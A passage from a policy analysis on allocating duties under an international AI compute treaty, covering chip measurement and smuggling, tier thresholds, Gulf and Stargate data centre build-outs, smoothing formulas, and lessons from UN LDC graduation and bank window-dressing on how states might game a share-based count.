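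Inspections can test the declarations. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and one of the two large cases in Epoch AI's smuggling data, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possible but unproven smuggling and allows for the chance that none went to China. Finding the gap took both the import records and the site visits. Inspectors could make the same comparison at a sample of sites.

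A chip registry would go further and record every chip from the factory through each sale to retirement. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes draft wording for a more modest step, an AI chip notification requirement in American export rules. Regulators could also check chips' locations remotely. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews a researcher who helped study this location verification, which American policymakers increasingly see as a way to detect smuggling.

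A registry is more practical for chips than for most goods because five companies design most of them and nearly all the advanced ones pass through Taiwan. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, however, so bringing it into a treaty system would be diplomatically difficult. The registry would initially miss chips already sold, but if the stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year, those chips would make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. The lasting gap would be Huawei's chips, which can go from factory to data centre without leaving China. To count them, a treaty would depend on Chinese declarations and on China letting inspectors in.

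### How much error can a tier boundary bear?

Take a country, D, with a measured 700,000 H100-equivalents in a world of 20 million. Its share is 3.5%, so a boundary at 3% puts it in the upper tier. The largest error that leaves a country in the right tier is

tolerable error = distance from the boundary ÷ measured share

For D, that is 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 14%. The tolerable error is 40% for a country measured at 5%, but only about 3% for one measured at 3.1%.

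Suppose D's stock is uncertain by 30% either way, which is fairly optimistic for today's public methods. Its true stock is then between 490,000 and 910,000, and its share between about 2.5% and 4.6%, so its tier is uncertain. The same is true of any country measured between 2.3% and 4.3%. Declarations backed by inspections might cut the error to 5%. D's share would then be between 3.3% and 3.7%, which is within the upper tier, and only countries measured between about 2.9% and 3.2% would be in doubt.

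These figures treat the uncertain world total as known, but errors common to all countries largely cancel out. If the method overstates every chip by 20%, D has 840,000 out of 24 million, which is still 3.5%. Errors do more damage when they affect one country more than others. Smuggling is the clearest case because it leaves chips counted in the wrong country. Epoch AI estimates Megaspeed's missing processors at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If D's customs records included a consignment of that size that had since left the country, its real stock would be 589,000, or 2.9% of the world total, and a single importer would have put D in the wrong tier.

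## How quickly would a compute-based list go stale?

Even a perfectly measured list starts to go out of date once the parties sign it, because some countries add chips faster than others. The United States and China would have stayed on any plausible list since 2023. Among countries with less compute, a single supercomputer was nearly enough to qualify at the start of 2023, but two years later the same machine contributed almost nothing toward a place. The Gulf states look like the most likely additions, though they have announced far more compute than they have switched on.

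### The time it takes to cross a threshold

The relative growth factor is a country's yearly growth in compute divided by the world's. If a country's stock grows sixfold in a year while the world's triples, the factor is 2 and the country's share doubles. With steady growth, the share after t years is

share = starting share × (relative growth factor)^t

Setting the share equal to the threshold and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

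t = ln(threshold ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(relative growth factor)

A country that starts at 0.5% has to quadruple its share to reach 2%. If its share doubles every year, this takes two years.

| Relative growth factor | Years from 0.5% to 1% | Years from 0.5% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 1.04 | 18 | 35 |

The rate in the bottom row is close to the rate under the climate convention, where China's share of emissions rose by a factor of about 1.03 a year. Shares on a compute list could change as much in a year or two as China's share of emissions did in a decade.

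The formula also applies to falling shares. If a country stops adding compute while the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, its relative growth factor is 1 ÷ 2.6, or 0.38, and its share falls from 2% to 1% in about nine months.

A projection that assumes smooth growth works badly for countries that start with almost no compute, because they add it in large steps. One new data center campus can raise a country's share of world compute from near zero to over 1% in a few months. For such a country, it is better to calculate the share by dividing the new site's compute by the world stock on the day the site opens.

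### How fast the world stock is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that perhaps 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year were running, assuming a three-month gap between sale and operation.

Quarterly additions to computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. When additions grow 2.5 times a year, growth of the whole stock gradually slows towards the same rate. Capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents at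 the end of 2026. The calculations below use that figure and assume growth of 2.5 times a year afterwards, unless otherwise stated.

At these rates, a country's share can shrink even when it adds compute quickly. If its compute doubles every year, its relative growth factor is about 0.77, and a 2% share falls to 1% in a little over two and a half years.

Even the largest data centres only just keep up with growth in total computing capacity. The record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A country that hosted the record site would have to host a new record-setting site about once a year to keep the share that the first one gave it.

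### What the Gulf states have built

Presidents Donald Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Its planned capacity is about a sixth of the roughly 30 gigawatts that all the world's AI data centres had at the beginning of 2026. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus with American partners. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI, whose data centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank is called Stargate.

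The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026, but by late November there was no public sign that they were running. In August, satellite images on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* explorer page showed two partly constructed buildings and no working capacity. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, updated on 23 November, still listed it as under construction and projected the full gigawatt for the first quarter of 2028. The official target had not changed. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) repeated it in late October, and on 17 November a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the 200 megawatts as due in 2026.

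War has complicated the plan. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Four of Reuters' sources said the 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of data centres spread across the country. Officials were considering air defences and underground halls. The first phase was expected to go ahead with some added protection, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

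Spreading the same chips over more sites would not change the UAE's national share, but it could make that share harder to measure, because satellite images show little of a data centre inside a mountain. The war also gives a state an understandable reason to keep data centre locations secret. In April, Iran's armed forces published a map identifying the Stargate site, whose location had not been public before, as a potential target.

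Saudi Arabia's main developer, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and has a target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and a pipeline of 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. All the country's data centres, including ordinary cloud and telecoms sites, had 467 megawatts in operation in the first quarter of 2026, up from 440 at the end of 2025 and 68 in 2021. These are ministry figures from IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), another press release.

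The main projects had reached very different stages by the autumn of 2026:

| Project | Announced | Contracts and money | Building work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 MW | G42 with American partners; layout under revision | First phase only |
| Stargate UAE, its first phase | 1,000 MW | About $30 billion | Two buildings partly built in August |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1,500 MW | Preliminary deal for 50 MW | First 100 MW begun |
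| Humain's largest campus | 6,000 MW | Infrastructure contractor chosen | Not reported |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW | Out to tender, about $1 billion | Not started |
| Humain and Nvidia expansion | 84 MW | 50 MW for an unnamed US customer | First chips planned for late 2026 |

Most of the Saudi entries come from three 2026 articles in the business magazine MEED: *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* identifies the Oxagon customer as Nebius. The 50 megawatts for an American customer come from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Some rows overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total.

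Funding is further behind than the announcements suggest. In September, Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion for 1,000 megawatts, including chips. At that price, $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 megawatts, though Humain could presumably also borrow.

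### From megawatts to shares

Developers announce data centres in megawatts, while a compute share needs H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = megawatts × H100-equivalents per megawatt

The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt rises with each generation of chips. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for three years running, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts those figures into H100-equivalents. The result is about 103,000 on 200 megawatts at the end of 2023 (roughly 500 per megawatt), 386,000 on 600 megawatts at the end of 2024 (roughly 640) and 1.7 million on 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025 (roughly 900). For Stargate UAE in early 2028, Epoch AI projects 2.02 million on 1,000 megawatts, or about 2,000 per megawatt.

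A simple estimate for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE might use 800 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Humain's expansion with Nvidia implies about that figure. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the expansion would put some 27,000 chips on 84 megawatts, and Epoch AI's catalogue counts a recent Nvidia GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. The world stock has grown from 20 million to about 52 million, and the site may open with better chips.

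| H100-equivalents per MW | 200 MW gives | Share of 20 million | Share of 52 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800, simple estimate | 160,000 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 900, OpenAI's average at end of 2025 | 180,000 | 0.9% | 0.35% |
| 2,000, projection for 2028 | 400,000 | 2.0% | 0.8% |

The original answer of 0.8% holds only if the site opens with chips as efficient as those expected in 2028. With 2025's average hardware, the share would be less than half that. If the treaty counts only running chips, the world total at the end of 2026 is perhaps 41 million, and the range becomes 0.4% to 1.0%.

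### Testing three lists

Suppose negotiators had drawn up one list at the start of 2023, another at the start of 2025 and a third now, using a cut-off of 1% or 2% of world compute. Working back from a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, and assuming it grew 3.3 times a year, gives about 560,000 at the start of 2023. Epoch AI's sales records for 2022 alone come to about half of that, so the estimate seems plausible once older chips are included.

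| List drawn up | World stock | Needed for 1% | Needed for 2% | Power for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 560,000 | 5,600 | 11,200 | About 11 MW |
| Start of 2025 | 6.7 million | 67,000 | 134,000 | About 105 MW |
| End of 2026 | 52 million | 520,000 | 1,040,000 | 260 to 580 MW |

The last column uses the OpenAI averages for the first two rows. The range in the third row runs from 2,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt down to 900.

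The United States and China pass both cut-offs on every date. The errors involve countries with smaller shares, and on the earliest list they would mostly have been countries that no longer qualified. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer opened in November 2022 with nearly 14,000 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to about 4,400 H100s. That was about 0.8% of the world stock, so Italy would have needed only a little more hardware to join the 1% list. If it had joined, a fixed list would have kept it in the upper tier even as Leonardo's share fell to 0.07% by the start of 2025 and below 0.01% now. To hold a steady share from the start of 2023 until today, a country had to increase its stock more than ninetyfold.

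Other countries with strong public supercomputing probably followed the same path. Epoch AI found that by May 2025, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal roles in its catalogue of AI clusters. Annex I's main fault was leaving out countries that grew, but a compute list from 2023 would also have wrongly kept countries whose compute did not grow.

Public figures for smaller states' shares are poor, so it is harder to say exactly which of them belong on the 2025 list, but the totals limit how many could qualify. If the United States has 72% and China 10%, at most 18 other countries can have at least 1%, and at most nine can have at least 2%. Analysts put all of Europe at 6% to 7% in early 2025 and about 5% now, so at most three European countries could have passed 2% then, and at most two could today.

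None of the three lists is clearly wrong about the Gulf states so far. Saudi Arabia would need between 260 and 580 megawatts of AI chips to pass 1% now. All its data centres together had 467 megawatts early this year, and most of that is unlikely to be AI hardware. The UAE's largest AI site is still being built. A 1% list that left out both countries at the start of 2025 would probably still be right nearly two years later, even though many gigawatts of capacity were announced in that time.

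### Why a gigawatt may not be enough

Stargate UAE could put the UAE on a list with a 1% threshold if it opens on time. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 145 million H100-equivalents in the middle of the first quarter of 2028. The site's projected 2.02 million would then be 1.4% of the total. Reaching a 2% threshold would take about 1.4 gigawatts of the same hardware.

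These results depend on the counting rule and on how fast world compute grows. If only running chips count, the UAE's share is nearer 1.8%. If growth in world compute also slows to 2.2 times a year, the share comes very close to 2%. The remaining gap is well within the error of current estimates, so a treaty body using a 2% boundary might have trouble deciding which side the UAE was on.

Delay has a larger effect than either. If the world stock triples every year, a campus that opens a year late with the same chips starts with a third of the share it would have had. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, the campus starts with 40%, which would reduce Stargate UAE's share from 1.4% to about 0.55%, below both cut-offs.

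A delayed campus would probably buy newer chips, though, which would recover part of the loss. Computing capacity per megawatt rose by a quarter in 2024 and by about 40% in 2025, and Epoch AI's projection for the UAE implies a similar pace to 2028. If a year's wait brings 40% more compute from the same power, the site opens at 0.4 × 1.4, or 56%, of its original share, which is about 0.8% for Stargate UAE. The owner has to be free to buy the newer chips, however, and supply may be limited. Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements suggest G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 state-of-the-art Nvidia chips a year. At Humain's ratio of about 320 chips per megawatt, the first 200 megawatts would need 64,000 chips, which is within one year's allowance. The full gigawatt would need about 320,000, or more than three years' worth, unless each newer chip draws much more power.

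Once the chips are installed, their share only falls. If nothing else opened in the UAE, Stargate's 1.4% would drop below 1% after about four months, or seven months if only running chips count. Under a threshold rule with yearly data, the country might spend a single year in the upper tier, or miss it if the measuring date fell at the wrong time. Under a list open to amendment, the UAE would stop qualifying soon after the parties finished discussing it.

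In practice the UAE plans to keep building, and the rest of the 5 gigawatts might hold its share up if it is added fast enough to keep pace with the world. Keeping pace is hard even for a country that builds quickly. In Saudi Arabia, for example, total data centre capacity grew more than sixfold between 2021 and 2025, or about 1.6 times a year. If the fraction of that capacity used for AI had stayed constant and the chips had improved by 40% a year, the country's AI compute would have grown about 2.2 times a year, and its share of the world total would still have fallen.

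### The same test by owner and by user

All of these shares count chips by location. Counting them by owner would probably make no difference for Stargate UAE, because Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner of the chips, but it could matter a great deal for the rest of the campus. The Commerce Department's announcement reserved the compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. If those companies bring their own chips, most of the campus's 5 gigawatts would count towards the United States, and the UAE's share would stay near the level that Stargate alone gives it.

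Saudi Arabia's early projects have a similar split. If the customers supply the hardware, 50 of the 84 megawatts in the Nvidia expansion would count as American. Half of Oxagon's first 100 megawatts would count for the Netherlands, where Nebius has its headquarters.

Counting by user moves almost all of Stargate UAE's compute to the United States, because OpenAI will use it to run its models. It would also make the American lead grow faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world, a relative growth factor of 1.33. The crossing-time formula then gives about 2.4 years for their share to double, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.5.

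Ownership of compute is already concentrating in the same way. According to Epoch AI, the five American companies that own most of the world's compute held 63% of it in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, a relative growth factor of about 0.87 a year. The average country outside the United States was therefore falling further below the cut-offs, even as its government announced new sites.

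China, which starts from just over 5%, could even drop off an ownership list. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips. If Nvidia keeps about 60% of the world market and China adds only Huawei's chips from now on, China's share would fall to around 2% by the end of 2027 and a little over 1% a year later. The real share should be higher, because this calculation leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, legal imports and smuggling. But China could still fall below a 2% cut-off, and an AI treaty would make little sense with China in the lower tier. Naming China in the text would avoid the problem.

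### Stargate in the United States and elsewhere

Most of Stargate is in the United States, and two of the planned American sites would each be larger than Stargate UAE. Neither had any running capacity in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that the site in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2 gigawatts and 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the last quarter of 2028. The developer promised its first building for late 2026. In Michigan, builders were working on the foundations of a 1.4-gigawatt campus projected to have 2.9 million H100-equivalents in the same quarter of 2028. A smaller site in Lordstown, Ohio, had some cleared land but no large data centre under construction, and Epoch AI gives no completion date for it.

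The Texas and Michigan sites would together hold a little over 2% of the world's compute stock at the end of 2028, so a country with only those two sites would qualify for either list. They do not affect whether the United States is listed, because it is already far above any cut-off, but they would affect its recalculated share and therefore its bill.

Planned data center capacity can also move between companies and sites without changing the national total much. At Abilene, Texas, Stargate's partners dropped an expansion to 2.1 gigawatts and decided to build that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. These changes would require updating a register of sites but not a list of countries.

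OpenAI announced smaller Stargate projects in Norway and Britain in 2025. The Norwegian plan was for 100,000 Nvidia chips and the British one for up to 31,000. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, the projects would supply about 0.5% and 0.15% of the world stock at the end of 2026. Neither would put its host over 1% by itself, so cancelling or delaying them could only make the existing list more accurate.

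### The announced gigawatts in 2031

The larger plans abroad mostly have no connection with Stargate. A compute forecast for the Europe 2031 scenario, which adapts the one in AI 2027, lists the gigawatt-scale projects announced in six countries outside the main regions and estimates European capacity from a database of known sites. It expects the world's AI data centres to reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031. If every project were running by then, the shares would look like this:

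| Country | Capacity in GW | Share of 370 GW |
|---|---|---|
| France | 7.8 | 2.1% |
| UAE | 5.0 | 1.4% |
| India | 5.0 | 1.4% |
| South Korea | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Canada | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 | 0.9% |
| Brazil | 2.5 | 0.7% |

France's figure includes existing sites, while the others cover only large announced projects, so Canada and Saudi Arabia could easily end up above 1%. Power is also a rough substitute for compute. It overstates China's share (11.5%, against about 5% in H100-equivalents) because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. It should be accurate enough for the countries in the table, which mostly buy American chips.

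A 2% list drawn up now would probably be missing one country by 2031, France. A 1% list might be missing four or five more. These would all be close to the threshold, and a delay of a year or two would keep most of them below it. The Gulf states get most of the attention, but they are not unusual in this group.

These shares also assume that growth in world compute, measured by power, slows from about 2.2 times a year today to 1.25 times by 2031, as shortages of chipmaking equipment begin to limit it. The slowdown would make a fixed list go stale faster in one respect, because latecomers could gain share more easily. While the world stock more than doubles every year, a latecomer's new campus starts losing share almost as soon as it opens. If world growth is 1.25 times a year, a country that doubles its compute every year multiplies its share by 1.6 annually and goes from 0.5% to 2% in about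 three years.

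## How should a formula be smoothed, and how might states game it?

A 1-gigawatt campus could lift the United Arab Emirates into an upper tier for one year, before growth elsewhere dropped it back down. Governments can't hire inspectors and write reporting rules that quickly, so a treaty that recalculates shares needs smoothing, such as averaging over several years or limiting how fast duties may change. But smoothing relies on old data, which badly understate a state's compute when it is growing fast.

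### What each setting costs

Drafters have six settings to choose. The right-hand column shows how each one, used alone, would treat a state whose share of world compute doubles every year.

| Setting | Example | Part of its current share that the state is charged for |
|---|---|---|
| Update interval: how often the treaty body recalculates | Every three years | 25% by the third year |
| Data lag: how old the newest figures are | One year | 50% |
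| Averaging period: how many years of data go into the share | Three years | 58% |
| Limit on yearly change | A rise of at most 50% a year | 75% after one year, 42% after three |
| Entry and exit margin | Enter at 3%, leave below 2.5% | All of it, because the margin only delays leaving |
| Notice period: the time between the result and the duty | One year | 50% |

These effects multiply, so choices that don't look extreme individually can have a large combined effect. A treaty with a one-year lag, a three-year average and a year's notice would charge the state for about 15% of its current share. If the treaty body also recalculated only every third year, the figure would fall to under 4% by the end of the cycle.

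Unlike the other smoothing methods, a 50% limit on yearly change leaves the state further below its true share each year that the doubling continues. An average holds it at 58% of its true share throughout. Percentage limits also work poorly for states that start near zero. If one new campus takes a country from 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute, and its assessed share can at most double each year, the assessed share would take four years to catch up. With a limit of one percentage point a year, it would take two.

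### Why averages suit incomes better than compute

For a three-year average, the loss depends only on the relative growth factor, written here as g:

averaged share ÷ current share = (1 + 1/g + 1/g²) ÷ 3

A one-year data lag divides the result by g once more.

| Yearly change in the state's share | Three-year average | With a one-year lag as well |
|---|---|---|
| Up 5% | 95% | 91% |
| Up 50% | 70% | 47% |
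| Doubles | 58% | 29% |
| Falls by 60% | 325% | 813% |

National incomes mostly fit the top row, where averaging does little harm. The third row shows a state whose compute is rising fast, and the same average misses most of its current compute. Under the UN scale's base periods and three-year timetable, that state would pay for about 6% of its current share in a scale's first year and 1.4% in its last. The bottom row shows a state that has stopped buying chips while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, so it would pay for several times its current share.

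Averaging has a second justification for incomes that mostly doesn't carry over. A country's income in dollars swings with exchange rates and recessions, so the average of several years may be closer to its normal capacity to pay than the latest figure is. A compute stock goes up in steps and the chips stay in place, so last year's lower figure says little about what the country can do now. (Averaging still reduces random measurement errors, but not errors that recur every year.)

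If drafters still want a three-year average, they can reduce its lag by averaging amounts instead of percentages. The treaty body would need no extra data. It would add up the state's stock over three years and divide by the world's total for the same years. Because stocks grow, the latest year would count most. For a state whose stock grows fivefold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, this method gives 79% of the state's current share, compared with 58% from averaging the three percentages.

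### How countries leave the UN's poorest category

The UN's category of least developed countries has an entry and exit margin, repeated reviews and long notice periods all in one. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2024 Country Snapshots* (2025) defines its members as low-income countries with structural impediments to sustainable development. Every three years the committee checks them on income per person, an index of health and education called human assets, and an index of economic and environmental vulnerability. These were the thresholds in 2024:

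| Measure | To enter | To leave |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human assets | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Vulnerability | 36 or more | 32 or less |

The income threshold for leaving the UN's list of least developed countries is 20% above the threshold for joining it. A country between the two keeps its current status, so a good harvest or a weak currency doesn't move it on and off the list. The exit thresholds appear in a map by the UN's economic and social department, UN DESA (2025), and the entry thresholds for income and human assets appear in Wikipedia's *Least developed countries*. The gap was also 20% in 2021, when the income thresholds were $1,222 and $1,018 (UN DESA 2021).

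To leave the list, a country normally has to meet two of the three exit thresholds at two reviews in a row, or have an income of three times the ordinary exit line. It then gets several years to prepare. At the 2024 review, according to the United Nations, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania met the criteria for the first time, so they have to wait for the 2027 review. The UN Committee for Development Policy recommended that Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal leave after five years' preparation. The income figures behind these decisions were averages for 2020 to 2022 (UN Committee for Development Policy, 2025), so a country leaving in 2029 will do so on data at least seven years old.

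Even then, the date can be postponed. Bangladesh began the process in 2018 and was due to leave on 24 November 2026. Less than four weeks before that date, the General Assembly extended Bangladesh's deadline to November 2029 and gave Nepal three more years as well, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). Both would have lost duty-free access to the European market. Bangladesh's finance ministry said the committee had found the country well past all three thresholds and unlikely to fall back, according to Xinhua's *Bangladesh granted 3 more years for LDC graduation*. Laos left on schedule on 24 November (WTO, 2026).

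This slowness is defensible for a poor country about to lose trade benefits, and the country's position changes little while it waits. But it would be a bad model for entry to the upper tier of a compute treaty. Two reviews three years apart, followed by three years of preparation, take six years. A state that crossed a 1% line and somehow doubled its share every year would by then have 64% of the world's compute.

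The 20% margin also transfers badly. If a state enters at 3%, leaves below 2.5% and stops building on the day it enters, growth in the world's stock pushes it out in about two and a half months. To keep such a state in the tier for a full year, the exit line would have to be at 1.2%, or 40% of the entry line. Preventing very short stays takes a much wider margin than filtering out noise in the data.

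### How banks shrink for the count

The most useful evidence on gaming comes from banks, because regulators score them every year on something very like a share of a world total. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors, wants extra capital in the banks whose failure would do most damage to the world's financial system. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, describe the method. The committee takes a sample of about 75 of the largest banks and 13 indicators of their activity, such as total exposures, lending across borders and payments handled. For each indicator it divides the bank's amount by the sample's total, and then it adds up the results with fixed weights:

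score = sum of (weight × bank's amount ÷ all banks' amount)

A bank that scores 1.3% joins the list of global systemically important banks and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. Each further percentage point of score moves it up a band, which usually adds another 0.5% of those assets. Banks can move up or down. In November 2026 the requirement for BNP Paribas was set to rise to 2% and that for the Japanese bank MUFG to fall to 1%, according to *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026).

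The weakness is that most of the indicators record a bank's position on the last day of its financial year, which the bank knows in advance. A bank that is just over a boundary for the rest of the year can avoid holding a great deal of extra capital by being just under it on that day, a practice regulators call window-dressing.

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, looked for window dressing in supervisory data on 166 banks in the European Union from 2014 to 2020. They estimated the banks' scores at the other quarter-ends and compared them with the official year-end scores. Up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements at a neighbouring quarter-end, ten because they would have been in a higher band and three because they would have joined the list. The lower requirements saved more than €31 billion of capital.

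Garcia and colleagues had no quarterly figures for banks outside the EU, whose totals also go into the score. If those banks shrank at year-end too, the estimates for the rest of the year would be too high. They therefore tested an extreme case in which the world total fell by 15% in the last quarter. Eleven banks still dropped a band or stayed off the list, though only five did in a stricter version that used estimated scores for every quarter. The exact count is therefore uncertain, but the pattern appeared in both versions.

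A dip at year-end could also have innocent causes, such as customers doing less business over the holidays. Naylor and colleagues therefore compared banks that had different amounts to gain from a dip, using data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. Fifteen of the banks were usually within 0.4 percentage points below a boundary, and the other 55 were above one or far away. They measured the face value of privately traded derivatives, which banks can reduce quickly.

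Before the capital rules began to apply in 2016, both groups cut these contracts by about 5% at year-end compared with the quarters on either side. Afterwards, the banks just below a boundary made larger cuts, reaching over 20% in 2019, while the others' cuts stayed about the same. Naylor and colleagues estimate the extra cut at 8 percentage points, or roughly €30 trillion of contracts a year, after controlling for size, business model and country. That is about half of the total year-end dip, even though this indicator makes up only a fifteenth of the score. The difference between the groups was smaller and no longer statistically significant in 2020 and 2021, and the evidence for short-term secured loans was weaker throughout.

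Banks just above a boundary cut less than those just below. Naylor and colleagues suggest that the banks above it expected supervisors, who can override the score, to move them back up if they fell below. Such discretion may deter gaming rather well, but a treaty body would find it much harder to use against a government than a supervisor does against a bank.

Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the regulators that the evidence of window-dressing was not robust. This complaint is fair for the secured loans, but it is hard to reconcile with the derivatives result, where only one of the two groups changed its behaviour when the incentive took effect.

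### A slow repair

The Basel Committee called window-dressing unacceptable in 2018. Its *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed scoring banks on averages of daily, month-end or quarter-end figures over the year instead of on year-end values. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2024), the committee saw an advantage in daily figures because they would remove the incentive to window-dress altogether. Quarter-end figures would leave banks four known dates to prepare for, and European banks already reduce some secured lending by about an eighth in the days before each quarter-end.

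In May 2026 the Basel Committee was still reviewing this work (Basel Committee, 2026). It announced the final amendments on 16 October, together with a consultation on the wider scoring method (Basel Committee, 2026). The committee's decisions have no legal force, so its members still have to put them into their own rules. A body of technical experts took eight years to agree on how to close a known loophole in its own formula. An AI treaty whose parties had to ratify such a repair would probably be no faster, which is a good reason to get the counting dates right in the first text.

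One-year averages can guard against gaming around a measurement date, and they understate a fast-growing share less than three-year averages do. If a state's share doubles every year, the average of its last four quarter-end shares is still about 79% of its current share.

### What is cheap to fake with data centres

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* that banks shrank more at year-end when they had more to gain and when their balance sheets were easier to adjust. No comparable studies exist for compute, but the same two conditions are a reasonable guide to where states would cheat. Unlike banks, though, states may care more about secrecy or prestige than about money, and they have no supervisor to check what they report.

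Dues alone would tempt few states to hide chips. In the three-country example, A has 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and pays $160 million towards the inspectorate. Hiding 2 million would cut its bill by about $4 million a year, but the hidden chips would be worth tens of billions. States have more reason to cheat when crossing a cut-off brings inspections or limits on building, just as the banks changed their behaviour most near the boundaries.

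**Timing purchases** is probably the cheapest method. If the count takes place on 31 December, a developer can delay connecting a new hall from the last week of December to the first week of January and lose almost nothing. Chips from the latest three months make up about a fifth of the stock of a state growing at the world's pace, and a third for one growing fivefold a year, so such delays could keep a good deal of compute out of the count. The hall is counted the following year, but by then the developer may have another one to delay.

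Switching chips off for the count is also cheap if the rule covers only running chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues implies a price of about $31,000 per H100. If that cost is spread over four years, idling 100,000 of them for one day a year would waste about $2 million, a small price for staying out of the upper tier. A rule that counts every chip installed and connected to power makes this much more awkward, because someone has to physically disconnect and reconnect the machines.

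**Holding just below a cut-off** restricts a state less than it seems to when the cut-off is a percentage. A state with 2.9% of a world stock of 52 million H100-equivalents has about 1.5 million. If the world stock grows 2.5-fold in the next year, the state can add another 2.3 million and still be at 2.9%. Under an absolute cut-off, it would have to stop building to stay below. If the treaty aims at restraint, a state that stays below the cut-off is complying. Staying below becomes a problem when the cut-off is meant to decide who gets inspected and several states settle just under it.

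How easily a state can game the formula by **placing chips abroad** depends on the attribution rule. If chips count toward the country where they are located, moving an installed data centre is slow and expensive, but building the next one in another country may add little cost. The duty then passes to the host country, or disappears if the host is outside the treaty. If chips count toward the country that owns or uses them, transferring them to a foreign subsidiary or signing a new rental contract is enough.

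A government that tries **under-declaring** faces a penalty only if it is caught. It would struggle to hide a gigawatt campus with its own substations, but it might leave out many small sites that look like ordinary buildings. A share has an advantage over an absolute count here, because one country's declaration affects what the others owe. The banks' scores are also relative, and the ECB (2023) points out that a change in one bank's balance sheet affects the others' scores. In the example, B and C would pay the $4 million that A saved, which gives both of them a reason to question A's figures.

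### When a bigger number is better

All of this assumes that states want their share to look small. If a larger share brings votes, a council seat or access to advanced chips, they will want it to look large, and might report planned sites as finished, keep retired chips on the register or claim chips that foreign companies own. Inspectors should find overstatement easier to catch than understatement, because they can ask to see the chips a state reports but can't find hidden chips without getting into the right building.

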